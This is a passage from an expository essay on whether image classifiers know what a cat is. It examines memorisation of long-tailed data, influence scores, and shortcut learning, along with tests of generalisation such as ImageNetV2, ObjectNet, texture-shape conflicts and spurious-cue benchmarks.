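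Feldman proved a general version of this. In his model, the expected error is at least the lowest achievable error plus a fixed amount for each subtype whose only training picture the learner fails to fit. That amount is the expected frequency of a subtype, given that it appeared once in the training set. In the example above, it is 0.0369/467, or about 0.00008.

He also calculated the added error for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subtype is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subtypes and 50,000 training pictures, about 17 percent of the pictures are the only ones of their subtype. A learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible rate. With ten equally common categories, that lowest rate would be about 15 percent.

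Step 4 matters most for the question about knowledge. It assumes what Feldman calls coupling, which means that a learner's answer for one member of a subtype must be linked to its answers for other members. A program that stored each label under the exact pixel values of a picture would have no coupling, because a picture of a second Sphynx would match nothing it had stored. A program that compares new pictures with remembered ones, as in exemplar theory, has coupling built in. Feldman thinks deep networks probably have it too.

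Even a system made of lookup tables can generalise if it looks up the right things. *Datamodels* (2022) cites a network that Chatterjee built from many small lookup tables. The network relied purely on memorisation and still did well on new pictures.

### How to measure memory and influence

Feldman defined a memorisation score for each training picture:

score = P(correct label, picture included in training) − P(correct label, picture left out)

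The probabilities are over repeated training runs, because networks start from random parameters and don't all turn out the same. If networks label a photograph of a Sphynx correctly 95 percent of the time when it was in the training set and 15 percent of the time when it was not, the photograph's score is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. A photograph of an ordinary tabby might be labeled correctly 99 percent of the time when it was in the training set and 98 percent when it was not, for a score of 0.01. A network trained on both photographs will probably get both right, but only its answer for the Sphynx depends heavily on having seen that photograph.

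"Correct" here means matching the label in the dataset, so a photograph of a dog mislabeled "cat" can have a very high score if networks classify it as "cat" only after training on it.

The influence of a training picture on a test picture is the difference in how often networks label the test picture correctly with and without the training picture in their training set. If networks label a picture of one Sphynx cat correctly 70 percent of the time after training on a picture of another, and 40 percent of the time otherwise, the training picture has an influence of 0.30 on the test picture. A training picture's memorisation score is its influence on itself.

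Measuring these scores directly for 50,000 pictures, with a standard error of 0.1, would take about five million training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained each network on a random 70 percent of the pictures. Each run therefore provides data for every picture's score, with 70 percent of the pictures included and 30 percent left out.

The researchers trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training photographs in 100 categories. Each photograph was in the training set for about 2,800 of these networks and left out for about 1,200. They also trained 4,000 networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 2,000 on ImageNet.

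### Do the memorised pictures help?

About 32 percent of the ImageNet training pictures had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. When Feldman and Zhang removed these pictures and trained again, accuracy on the test pictures fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points when they removed the same number at random. Random removal would also take out about a third of the memorised pictures, so the comparison understates how much more those pictures contribute to accuracy. But removing a picture also removes what a network could have learned from it about features it shares with other pictures, so the loss isn't all due to memory.

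A second test addresses the long-tail argument more directly. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which a training picture had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on a test picture with the same label. They found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and only 35 in MNIST, where the digits vary much less.

The CIFAR-100 pairs included 888 of the 10,000 test pictures, and for 774 of these, only one training picture had such a large influence. Retraining without the training pictures in the pairs lowered overall accuracy from 76.06 to 73.52 percent. Accuracy on the 888 test pictures fell from 72.14 to 45.38 percent, which accounts for nearly all of that loss. Remembering the training pictures mainly helped with a few new pictures that looked like them, as Feldman's argument predicts.

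Most memorised pictures were not in any pair. In CIFAR-100, 18,099 training pictures had memorisation scores of at least 0.25, and at most 6 percent of them had a large measured influence on a test picture. Some of the others may have helped slightly with several pictures, or belonged to subtypes that happened to be missing from the test set. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, notes that some memorised pictures have no significant effect on any test picture. This doesn't refute Feldman's argument, which allows for useless memories, but it does mean that a high memorisation score alone is weak evidence that a memory is useful.

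Feldman and Zhang also tested whether networks memorise exceptions only in their last layer. They took a network trained on all the pictures, kept its earlier layers fixed, and retrained the last layer on random subsets. Only 38 pictures now had scores of at least 0.25. The earlier layers already represented the odd pictures much like others in their category, so leaving those pictures out when retraining the last layer made little difference. A network's memory of single pictures is therefore hard to separate from its general way of representing pictures.

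### What happens when a network memorises less?

If memorisation helps with rare subtypes, preventing it should hurt accuracy on them. Differentially private training protects people's data by strictly limiting how much any one example can change the network. Feldman cites an experiment in which private training lowered accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8 to 82.7 percent. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) gives a similar explanation, that networks can recognise atypical pictures only by memorising their peculiarities. But private training also adds noise to everything the network learns, so we can't attribute the whole loss to reduced memorisation.

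In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave each training picture a second, random label and trained an extra output layer to predict it from the network's internal representation of the picture. The layer can succeed only if the representation retains details of individual pictures. On ImageNet, it predicted about 70 percent of the random labels, even though the rest of the network was trained only on the true ones.

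Becker and colleagues then penalised the network whenever this layer succeeded. Test accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points to 68.5 percent on ImageNet but fell on CIFAR-100. They suggest that the difference comes from how well the training pictures cover each category. A network that memorises less has to rely on features that a category's pictures share. These features are typical of the category when there are many pictures, but they may be accidental when there are few, and resemblance to a single remembered picture can then be a better guide.

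Two further results fit this explanation. The penalty stopped helping when the researchers trained on smaller parts of ImageNet. When they made some ImageNet categories rare, the penalised network failed to learn those with fewer than 80 training pictures.

Memorisation seems to help with rare cases, as Feldman argued, but a network with enough examples may do better with less of it. The ImageNet result doesn't show that a network can do without memorisation, because the penalty applied only to the last layer of the representation, and memorisation increased in some earlier layers. When Becker and colleagues penalised every layer, memorisation fell throughout but test accuracy didn't improve.

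They also criticise Feldman's score. On CIFAR-100, it had a correlation of only 0.08 with how often the extra layer predicted a picture's random label. They think it measures how well a network can generalise to a picture from the others. But that is an advantage for the question of knowledge, because the score then shows whether the answer "cat" depended on having seen that particular picture. Remembering details of an individual is compatible with knowing its category. A woman who can recognise her own tabby among hundreds would also have known it was a cat the first time she saw it.

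Some researchers doubt that the long-tail argument applies widely. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), another survey, says it is unclear how far its theoretical results carry over to more typical datasets. Arpit and colleagues had found that suitable training methods could reduce a network's ability to fit noise without making it less accurate on real data. Feldman replied that nearly all of those networks still fitted their true training labels almost perfectly, so they could still have been memorising the labels of unusual examples.

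*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorisation has benefits beyond the subtypes in Feldman's model, because a network can combine rare features it has memorised separately. For example, a network that has memorised one image of a Sphynx and one of a cat in a veterinary cone might recognise a Sphynx in a cone.

Memorising single images can also stop a network from learning about the category. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that learn a simple cue for most of the data and memorise the exceptions. Suppose 95 of 100 training cats are on sofas. A network can label these by the sofa and memorise the other five. It then makes no mistakes on the training pictures, so nothing pushes it to learn about ears or pupils. Each of the five memories might have been harmless alone, but together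 they remove the errors that would have shown the sofa to be a bad cue.

### Mislabelled pictures and near-duplicates

Remembering a picture adds to a network's knowledge of a category if it helps the network recognise other members. If remembering one Sphynx lets it recognise others, the network has learned about cats from that picture, much as a child does when someone tells her that the first Sphynx she sees is a cat. Remembering that a certain grey blur behind a sofa is labelled "cat" helps only with that picture, so it adds nothing to what the network knows about cats, but it doesn't erase what the network has learned from other pictures.

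Memorising a mislabelled picture can make a network's answers about new animals worse. If the only Sphynx in the training set is labelled "dog", a network may memorise the label and then call other Sphynxes dogs. But during training, the network can't distinguish this picture from a correctly labelled one of a rare subtype. Feldman concludes that it should still memorise the labels of such single pictures if they are likely enough to be right. If three of 100 single pictures have wrong labels, memorising all of them teaches the network 97 subtypes correctly and three incorrectly.

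Memorising single images is a worse policy for common subtypes. A network trained on thousands of correctly labelled tabbies can infer the right label for another, so memorising a wrong label is unnecessary and may be harmful. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) notes that memorising wrong labels significantly lowers test accuracy in typical settings. Becker and colleagues' penalty also improved accuracy substantially when they added wrong labels to ImageNet.

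More data can sometimes show whether a picture that a network has memorised is atypical but valid, or noisy. *APEX* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds and reports that networks learn them differently. Further examples would reduce the uncertainty about atypical pictures but not about noisy ones. For instance, a second and third Sphynx labelled "cat" would make it clear that the first label wasn't a mistake.

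Near-duplicates cause a different problem, because they can hide memorisation. Suppose a training set contains two almost identical photographs of the same odd-looking cat. Leaving one out of training hardly changes the network's accuracy on it, since the network can still learn from the other, so both have memorisation scores near zero. Leaving out both might lower accuracy on them from 95 to 15 percent.

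In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) found a real photograph in CIFAR-10 that a near-duplicate influenced about as much as the photograph influenced itself. The near-duplicate's influence was 0.6681 and the photograph's own was 0.6680, measured by how much a training picture reduced the network's penalty for error rather than by the change in accuracy. Because a picture's influence on itself can be misleading, they recommend looking at the influence of all the training pictures on it.

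When a test picture has a near-duplicate in the training set, a classifier's memory of that one scene looks like knowledge that extends to new pictures. Barz and Denzler, in *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019), found that 3.3 percent of CIFAR-10 test pictures and 10 percent of CIFAR-100 test pictures had near-duplicates in the training set.

Near-duplicate pictures account for some of the evidence for the long-tail argument. Feldman and Zhang report that influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. More than 80 percent of the influences were lower, and most of those came from similar pictures in different series. Becker and colleagues found that their penalty hurt performance less on a version of CIFAR-100 without the duplicates, so part of the apparent benefit of remembering images in the original dataset came from repeated pictures.

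A network that has memorised a photograph of a cat and recognises a second one taken a moment later may have learned only what that cat looked like then. To find out whether remembering the first photograph helps the network recognise cats in general, we would have to measure how it affects the network's classification of other cats, photographed elsewhere.

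## Which tests of generalisation tell knowledge from a shortcut?

A ZDNet writer suggested that a program that really knows what a cat is would recognise a likeness that extends beyond a single picture. Any classifier that does well on new photographs meets this standard in some sense, even one that relies on sofas to identify cats. The standard is useful only if we specify which new pictures the classifier must get right.

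A horse exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s illustrates the same point. Hans, owned by a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten, answered sums by tapping a hoof. He could answer sums he had never heard before, and he answered strangers as well as his owner. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask Hans questions whose answers they did not know, and in other trials kept him from seeing the questioner. Hans mostly failed in both kinds of trial. Questioners who knew the answer had been making a tiny movement, without noticing it, when the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped tapping when he saw it.

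*GridVQA-X* (2026), a paper on evaluating explanations of AI models, uses the term "Clever Hans effect" for models that seem to do a task correctly but rely on unintended signals or dataset artifacts. This is also called shortcut learning. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but fails when conditions change.

Testing Hans on more sums would never have exposed him, because the cue came with every sum. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls the general principle here severity. She explains in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* that data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had little chance of showing the claim to be false. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues applied this principle in 2023 to claims that neural networks recognise objects as people do.

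As an invented example, suppose a classifier that responds to the animal has a 97 percent chance of doing well on new pictures from the training collection, and one that responds to sofas has a 95 percent chance. A good result then multiplies the odds that we have the first classifier rather than the second by only 1.02. If we test with cats on lawns and dogs on sofas instead, the chances might be 90 and 2 percent, and a good result multiplies the odds by 45.

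The table lists five kinds of test, roughly from the least to the most severe.

| Test | What a pass rules out | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures from the same source | Rote memory of the training pictures | Any cue that runs through the collection, such as sofas |
| Pictures from a new source | Cues found only in the first collection | Cues that both collections share |
| The usual cue removed | Dependence on that cue | Dependence on another cue |
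| Cues in conflict | A cue that overrides the animal | Other cues that still agree with the animal |
| Drawings and silhouettes | Dependence on fur, colour and lighting | A response to outlines alone |

### New pictures from the same source

Researchers usually measure accuracy on pictures set aside from the training collection. This test detects a network that has only memorised random labels, but a network that relies on shortcuts can still pass it.

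Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest part of each picture that was enough for a confident answer. Their procedure for the tiny photographs in CIFAR-10 works like this:

1. Run the network on a picture and note its answer, for example "cat".
2. Blank out each pixel in turn, by giving it the average value over all pictures, and record how far the network's confidence in "cat" falls.
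3. Permanently blank the pixel whose loss matters least.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the remaining pixels until none are left. This ranks the pixels, with those that survive longest at the top.
5. Keep just enough of the top pixels for the network to answer "cat" with at least 99 percent confidence.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, so ranking them one at a time takes about 525,000 runs of the network. ImageNet pictures are much larger, so the researchers estimated the importance of all the pixels in one calculation and blanked many at a time.

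On average, less than 5 percent of a CIFAR-10 picture was enough for a network to reach 99 percent confidence. Carter and colleagues then kept the top 5 percent of pixels in every picture, about 51, and blanked the rest. They tested networks trained on whole pictures, and also trained new networks on only the remaining pixels. The table gives the percentage of test pictures each network classified correctly.

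| Network | Trained and tested on whole pictures | Trained on whole pictures, tested on top 5% | Trained and tested on top 5% | Trained and tested on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

The networks trained on whole pictures were slightly more confident, on average, when 95 percent of the picture was missing. Four people classifying pictures from only the top-ranked 5 percent of pixels were right 19.2 percent of the time, against about 94 percent for people who see whole pictures. Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for finding strong evidence for a category in parts of a picture that mean nothing to a person. Unlike an adversarial example, such a picture is altered only by blanking out pixels.

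The networks trained on the top pixels did almost as well on the top pixels of new pictures as ordinary networks do on whole ones. They had learned patterns that carry over from the training pictures to the test pictures, not just memorised the pixels. A network could therefore get more than 92 percent of test pictures right without using anything a person would recognise as part of a cat, so test accuracy is weak evidence that it knows what a cat is.

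This argument has a gap, because a trained network chose the pixels in the test pictures too, using each whole picture. Its choice of pixels may reveal its answer, and the second network may have learned to infer that answer from their pattern. Carter and colleagues partly guarded against this by selecting pixels for the category that the first network predicted, even when it was wrong, so the selection could not reveal a correct answer that the first network had missed. But the first network was right more than 92 percent of the time, so its answers alone would be enough to explain the second network's accuracy.

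The random pixels avoid this problem because no network chose them. Networks trained on them were right about half the time, five times as often as guessing. So networks can classify many CIFAR-10 images correctly from about 51 scattered pixels, though with much lower accuracy than the headline result suggests.

A set of pixels can also be enough for a network to classify an image without being what it normally relies on. People can recognise a cat through a gap in a fence, but they don't rely only on narrow strips when they see the whole animal. A network may similarly have several independent grounds for its answer, as the cat and dog classifier in the StylEx experiment probably did. Unlike the networks, however, people cannot see a cat in the remaining pixels at all. The patterns also differed between networks. One ResNet18 classified its own selections with 94.8 percent accuracy, but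 a second ResNet18 trained on the same whole pictures reached only 25.8 percent on them.

On ImageNet, the pixels sufficient for a network's classification often lay outside the object. A network relied on bamboo to classify one picture of a giant panda, and on the plate and table to classify one of a pizza. Carter and colleagues found two partial remedies. Averaging the outputs of several networks made the sufficient sets of pixels larger. Blanking a random fifth of the pixels during training and testing lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures by one to three percentage points, but raised it by five to six points on corrupted ones, such as blurred or noisy pictures.

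### Pictures from a new source

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second ImageNet test set, now known as ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, uploaded in a similar period, and paid workers to check the labels under the original instructions. Accuracy on the 10,000 new pictures was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the old ones. The best network's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent.

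An obvious suspicion was that ten years of tuning on the same test pictures had inflated the scores. If so, newer networks should have lost more than older ones, and they lost less. Recht and colleagues found that this formula predicted a network's accuracy on the new pictures well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A network that scores 60 percent on the old test should score 46.4 percent on the new one, and a network that scores 80 percent should score 68.6 percent. The ranking of the networks hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder and that the networks could not generalise even across this small difference.

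Much of the drop came from a statistical bias in how researchers had matched the difficulty of the two sets. They had matched them using the share of workers who agreed that a picture showed its category. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured these shares again and corrected the bias, which left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. ImageNetV2 therefore provides fairly encouraging evidence that the networks generalise, but it is a mild test. The new pictures come from the same website, where pandas presumably still appear among bamboo, so they contain most of the old shortcuts.

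Testing on data from a new source can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers, so the one with the higher original test accuracy may be the worse choice. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) compared two programs that sort texts by whether they are about Christianity or atheism. The first was trained on newsgroup messages that included revealing headers and the names of frequent writers. The second was trained on the same messages after people had removed many of these features by hand. On other newsgroup messages, the first program scored 94.0 percent and the second 88.6. On web pages about the same subjects, where guessing would score 50 percent, the first scored 57.3 and the second 69.0.

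*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) tests classifiers on photographs taken under deliberately varied conditions. Nearly 6,000 paid workers photographed household objects in their own homes. An app assigned each object a random room, camera angle and rotation, so a chair might lie on its back in a bathroom. The collection has 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object. On the 113 kinds that also occur in ImageNet, six well-known networks performed 40 to 45 percent worse than on ImageNet, and ResNet-152 got only 29 percent right. In a preliminary test, seven people got about 95 percent right.

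The random assignment lets us see what caused the errors. Accuracy varied by about 15 percent between the best and worst rooms, 20 percent between rotations and 15 percent between camera angles. When Barbu and colleagues looked only at the most favourable conditions, accuracy mostly returned to its usual level. So the networks had relied on objects appearing in their usual places and positions.

*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) argues that ImageNet networks train on pictures of single objects, while ObjectNet pictures also show other things. Part of the drop in accuracy on ObjectNet may come from networks labelling a different object in the picture, which is not the same failure as being unable to recognise the intended one. ObjectNet also has no cats or dogs, because its makers left out living things that people could not safely pose.

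### Taking the usual cue away

Pfungst's test was more direct than a change of source, because he had a particular cue in mind and removed it. The best-known example with pictures is a classifier of wolves and huskies in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The researchers built it to fail, though people often retell the story as an accidental failure. They trained a simple classifier on 20 hand-picked photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

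The experiment studied how people judged the classifier. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw its answers for ten pictures. The classifier got eight right, and its two mistakes were on a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. Ten students said they would trust it in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might use. After the students saw which parts of each picture had affected the answer, only three trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the snow.

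So even trained people can miss a shortcut when they are shown the cases that reveal it. The experiment is not evidence that ordinary classifiers rely on backgrounds, because no other rule fitted the 20 pictures this one was trained on as simply.

Later researchers looked for shortcuts that nobody had planted. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) showed people the image regions that most strongly activated a network's internal features and asked whether each feature belonged to the object or to something else. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus and colleagues, 2023) reversed the removal test by collecting real photographs that contained a suspicious cue but not the object, such as a hummingbird feeder with no hummingbird. It found that the cue alone was often enough to make a classifier assign the object's label.

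A network that still recognises a hummingbird without a feeder does not need the feeder, but it might still label every feeder "hummingbird". To rule out both kinds of reliance on sofas in a cat classifier, we would need to test it on pictures of cats without sofas and of sofas without cats.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

In a conflict test, each picture contains evidence for two categories. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made such pictures with a program that redraws one picture in the style of another. One had a cat's outline and an elephant's wrinkled grey skin. People saw a cat, but ResNet-50, a widely used network, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64 percent.

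ResNet-50 is a convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies the same small filters all over a picture. Geirhos and colleagues tested ResNet-50, three other CNNs and a group of people on 1,280 pictures whose shape and texture matched different categories, with 16 categories to choose from. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time. ResNet-50 chose it 22.1 percent of the time, and the four networks ranged from 17.2 to 42.9 percent.

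The training pictures may explain this. Geirhos and colleagues also tested a network that could only examine patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain the outline of an animal. The correct label was among its five best guesses for 70.0 percent of ImageNet pictures. A network can therefore do well on ImageNet by using small surface details, and training does little to make it learn more than the task requires.

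The researchers repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose shape over texture 81 percent of the time. It was also more accurate than one trained on the original pictures under almost every kind of distortion they tried. The network's design therefore does not make a preference for texture unavoidable.

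For several years, many researchers took this as proof that CNNs see textures where people see shapes. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute it and find three faults in the experiment:

- The "textures" also contained colours and pieces of outline, so an answer that seemed to follow the texture might have followed one of those.
- The texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave it more of the picture than the shape had.
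- People answered by clicking on small icons that showed the outlines of the categories, which may have steered them towards shape.

Preferring a cue is different from relying on it. A network might follow texture when texture and shape conflict, because texture is more conspicuous, yet still do well without it. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one kind of information at a time. They cut pictures into squares and shuffled the squares to disturb the shape, smoothed surfaces to reduce the texture, and removed the colour. Twenty people and 12 networks classified the altered pictures. The table shows the percentage of its original accuracy that each kept.

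| | 9 shuffled squares | 36 shuffled squares | Smoothed texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with captions, came closest to people in every column. The basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when the texture was smoothed, but almost three quarters when the squares were small enough to break up local shapes, such as an ear or a paw. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence.

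These results correct the earlier claim, but they don't make the basic network seem much more like a person, since it still fails on pictures that people mostly recognise. The new method also has weaknesses. Smoothing leaves some texture behind, and shuffling adds edges between the squares. Some of the training methods resemble the alterations used in the test, which may have given those networks an advantage. Most of the pictures were also ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence.

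Not every response to texture is a shortcut. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on satellite pictures depend more on texture, which makes sense when the categories include fields and residential areas. Fur is also a real feature of cats. A response to texture becomes a problem when it outweighs everything else, so that the classifier labels a cat-shaped patch of elephant skin "elephant" or a fur cushion "cat".

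### Drawings and silhouettes

Geirhos and colleagues tested people and neural networks on black silhouettes of objects, which have no fur, colour or background, and on images that kept only the edges. People recognised far more silhouettes than the networks did, and the difference was even larger for the edge images.

It is impressive if a network trained only on photographs can recognise drawings, because it must have learned something about form that still works when nearly everything else is removed. A failure is harder to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that their networks had never seen anything like a line drawing, and that networks generally do badly when the overall statistics of pictures change. They therefore preferred the conflict test, whose pictures look more like photographs.

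Passing a test can be strong evidence that a classifier knows what a cat is, even if failing it is weak evidence that it doesn't. A classifier that cannot recognise a line drawing of a cat may know a good deal about cats but lack experience of drawings. That lack of experience would not explain why a classifier calls an empty sofa a cat.

### How do recent models do?

Networks have improved greatly on most of these tests. Many recent ones learn from captioned pictures, as CLIP does. To classify a photograph, such a model compares it with phrases like "a photo of a cat" and chooses the closest match, without training on the test's categories. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports the following percentages for one such model, trained on 5.4 billion captioned pictures.

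| Test collection | Correct |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 85.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 80.2 |
| ObjectNet, categories shared with ImageNet | 88.2 |
| Artistic and other renditions of objects | 96.5 |
| Sketches | 76.5 |

The collections cover different categories, so their scores are not directly comparable. But 88.2 percent on ObjectNet is far above the 29 percent that ResNet-152 scored in 2019, so the claim that image classifiers fail when a chair lies on its side is out of date.

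It is less clear what this success rules out. ObjectNet was a new source for networks trained only on ImageNet, but a collection of billions of pictures from the web probably contains chairs in every position, along with cartoons, sculptures and pencil drawings of cats. Testing a model trained on such a collection with sketches may be more like showing it new pictures from the same source than testing whether its knowledge extends to an unfamiliar medium. But varied training pictures also make many shortcuts less useful, since a model that has learned to label cats in photographs, paintings and sketches can't have relied only on sofas.

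Tests with deliberate shortcuts give a less favourable picture. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 publicly available CLIP-type models. In one test, UrbanCars, the model has to tell city cars, such as compacts, from country cars, such as pickups. Each picture combines one type of car with a city or country background and a city or country object, such as a traffic light or a cow, which gives eight groups. A model's score is its accuracy in its worst group, often one where the background and object both suggest the wrong type of car.

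Three of the models show how little ordinary accuracy reveals about this:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Worst group in UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-gopt-16-SigLIP2-384 | 85.0 | 73.6 |
| ViT-SO400M-14-SigLIP-384 | 83.1 | 86.4 |
| ViT-bigG-14-worldwide-378 | 83.0 | 31.2 |

With two possible answers, 31.2 percent is worse than tossing a coin, so the background and the object must often have overridden the car.

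Sarridis and colleagues also ranked all the models by size and by performance. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between size and accuracy was 0.68 for ImageNet, 0.48 for a test with one shortcut, and 0.05 for UrbanCars. When models differed only in size, the larger one scored 4.2 percentage points lower on UrbanCars on average, though the results varied a lot and were split almost evenly between gains and losses. The amount of training data correlated more strongly with UrbanCars accuracy, at 0.41. Careful data selection also seemed to help. Models trained on one curated collection averaged 78.7 percent on UrbanCars, against 54.1 percent for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size.

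The largest of these models has 3.6 billion parameters, so the study does not cover the leading chat assistants of 2026, which can reason about a picture before they answer. Reasoning alone may not prevent shortcuts. *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025) notes that models that answer questions about pictures often exploit accidental associations, and can do so more after further training on a task. It therefore divides the work between two models. One looks at the picture but may only answer short factual questions about it. The other never sees the picture, but chooses the questions and draws the conclusion. On a test of real-world shortcuts, this raised the results of two fairly small models by 16.3 and 6.8 percent. Shortcuts seem to have less influence when a model has to state what is in a picture before interpreting it.

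### When does a failure show a lack of knowledge?

Bowers and colleagues argue that researchers have been far too lenient with neural networks. In an experiment that Mayo describes, people and networks learned to sort objects by how their parts were arranged, such as one part being above another. Both did well on new objects with the same arrangement. The experimenters then kept the parts but swapped their positions. People changed their answers, but the networks did not. The networks had learned which parts were present, and only a test that changed the arrangement while keeping the parts could reveal this.

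Bowers and colleagues blame the shortage of such tests partly on reviewers and editors, who they say prefer studies that make networks seem humanlike. In a comment on Mayo's article, Bowers sees only a little progress, such as a competition for tests that make models fail. He reports that two leading conferences rejected a toolkit for such experiments three times in all, and that one reviewer asked how it would help improve the models.

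Bowers and colleagues want to test the claim that networks work as people do. A classifier could work differently from a person and still know what a cat is, as a pigeon might. But any claim to knowledge should also be tested severely, with a test that a classifier relying on a shortcut would fail.

In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone cautioned against assuming that a machine that fails a test lacks the knowledge being tested. Psychologists distinguish what someone knows, their competence, from what they do on a particular occasion, their performance. A person who misreads a word in dim light still knows how to read. Firestone argued that the same distinction applies to machines, and that a fair comparison should give people and machines similar tasks under similar limits.

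People also fail on unfamiliar pictures. In the experiment by Carter and colleagues, people correctly identified only 19 percent of pictures that kept just 5 percent of their pixels, and nobody would conclude that they didn't know what a cat is. They had no practice with such pictures, while some of the networks had trained on thousands. When Burgert and colleagues cut pictures into 36 squares and shuffled them, people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second lost almost a quarter of their accuracy. The ObjectNet pictures that people consistently got wrong showed unusual objects or were taken from angles that hid the object's form.

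The task can also hide what people know, because they can only choose one of 16 categories or a "not clear" button. When Burgert and colleagues cut pictures into nine squares and shuffled them, people kept 96.5 percent of their accuracy. A person who labels a shuffled picture of a cat "cat" can see that the head is in the wrong place but has no way to report it, so the answer is the same as that of a network that may have no information about where a cat's head belongs.

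There is some evidence that networks can contain information they don't use in their answers. Burgert and colleagues mention earlier studies which found that the deeper layers of CNNs contained information about shape, though the CNNs did not consistently use it to classify pictures. One way to look for such unused information is to retrain only a network's last layer. If this corrects the failure, the network already had the information and only needed to use it differently.

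Barbu and colleagues tried this with ResNet-152 on ObjectNet. Accuracy rose from 29 to 45 percent with 16 new pictures per shared category, and to only 50 percent with 64. Some of the original failure was therefore a failure of performance, but the model remained far below the 95 percent that people achieved, and most of the original gap was still there. Either the information was missing from the earlier layers or it was in a form the last layer could not use.

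Firestone's distinction between performance and competence gives us good reason not to infer ignorance from a single failure on strange material. It gives us much less reason to discount the error when a classifier calls a sofa a cat in an ordinary, well-lit photograph. The distinction also applies to success, since Clever Hans gave correct answers for years without being able to do arithmetic.

### Is there a threshold?

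Accuracy on these tests doesn't show where knowledge begins. When Carter and colleagues showed people 5, 30 and 50 percent of an image's pixels, people's accuracy rose with the share they saw. It would be arbitrary to pick one share and say that only someone who succeeds there knows what a cat is, or to require 90 percent accuracy on sketches rather than 80.

Each test rules out only the shortcuts that depend on the features it changes. A classifier that recognises cats without a sofa in the image may still rely on collars, and one that needs neither may rely on something no one has thought of. No finite series of tests can therefore rule out every shortcut. The same is true of tests on people, but we know more about how people learn and what they can see, so we have fewer alternatives to rule out.

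The distinction between following the animal and following a cue seems to be more than a matter of degree. If a classifier always follows the cue when the two indicate different labels, it was never recognising cats, even if it labelled every picture in the original collection correctly. Real classifiers sometimes follow the animal and sometimes the cue, and we can measure how often they follow the animal over each cue.

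How much testing is enough depends on what we want to claim about the classifier. New photographs from one town may be enough to show that it can sort that town's pets, though choosing the photographs raises the same difficulty as it did for reliability. The claim that it can recognise cats in general requires at least images from a new source and images in which the most likely shortcuts would give the wrong answer. Drawings are necessary only for the further claim that it recognises the form of a cat in any medium.

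The cat and dog classifier in the StylEx experiment has passed the easiest of these tests, and the edited photographs showed that it responds to parts of the animal. But Lang and colleagues did not report testing it on cats against backgrounds typical of dogs, or on backgrounds with the animals removed, so we don't know how it would label an animal in surroundings typical of the other species.

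## Are predictive patterns that people cannot see knowledge or artifacts?

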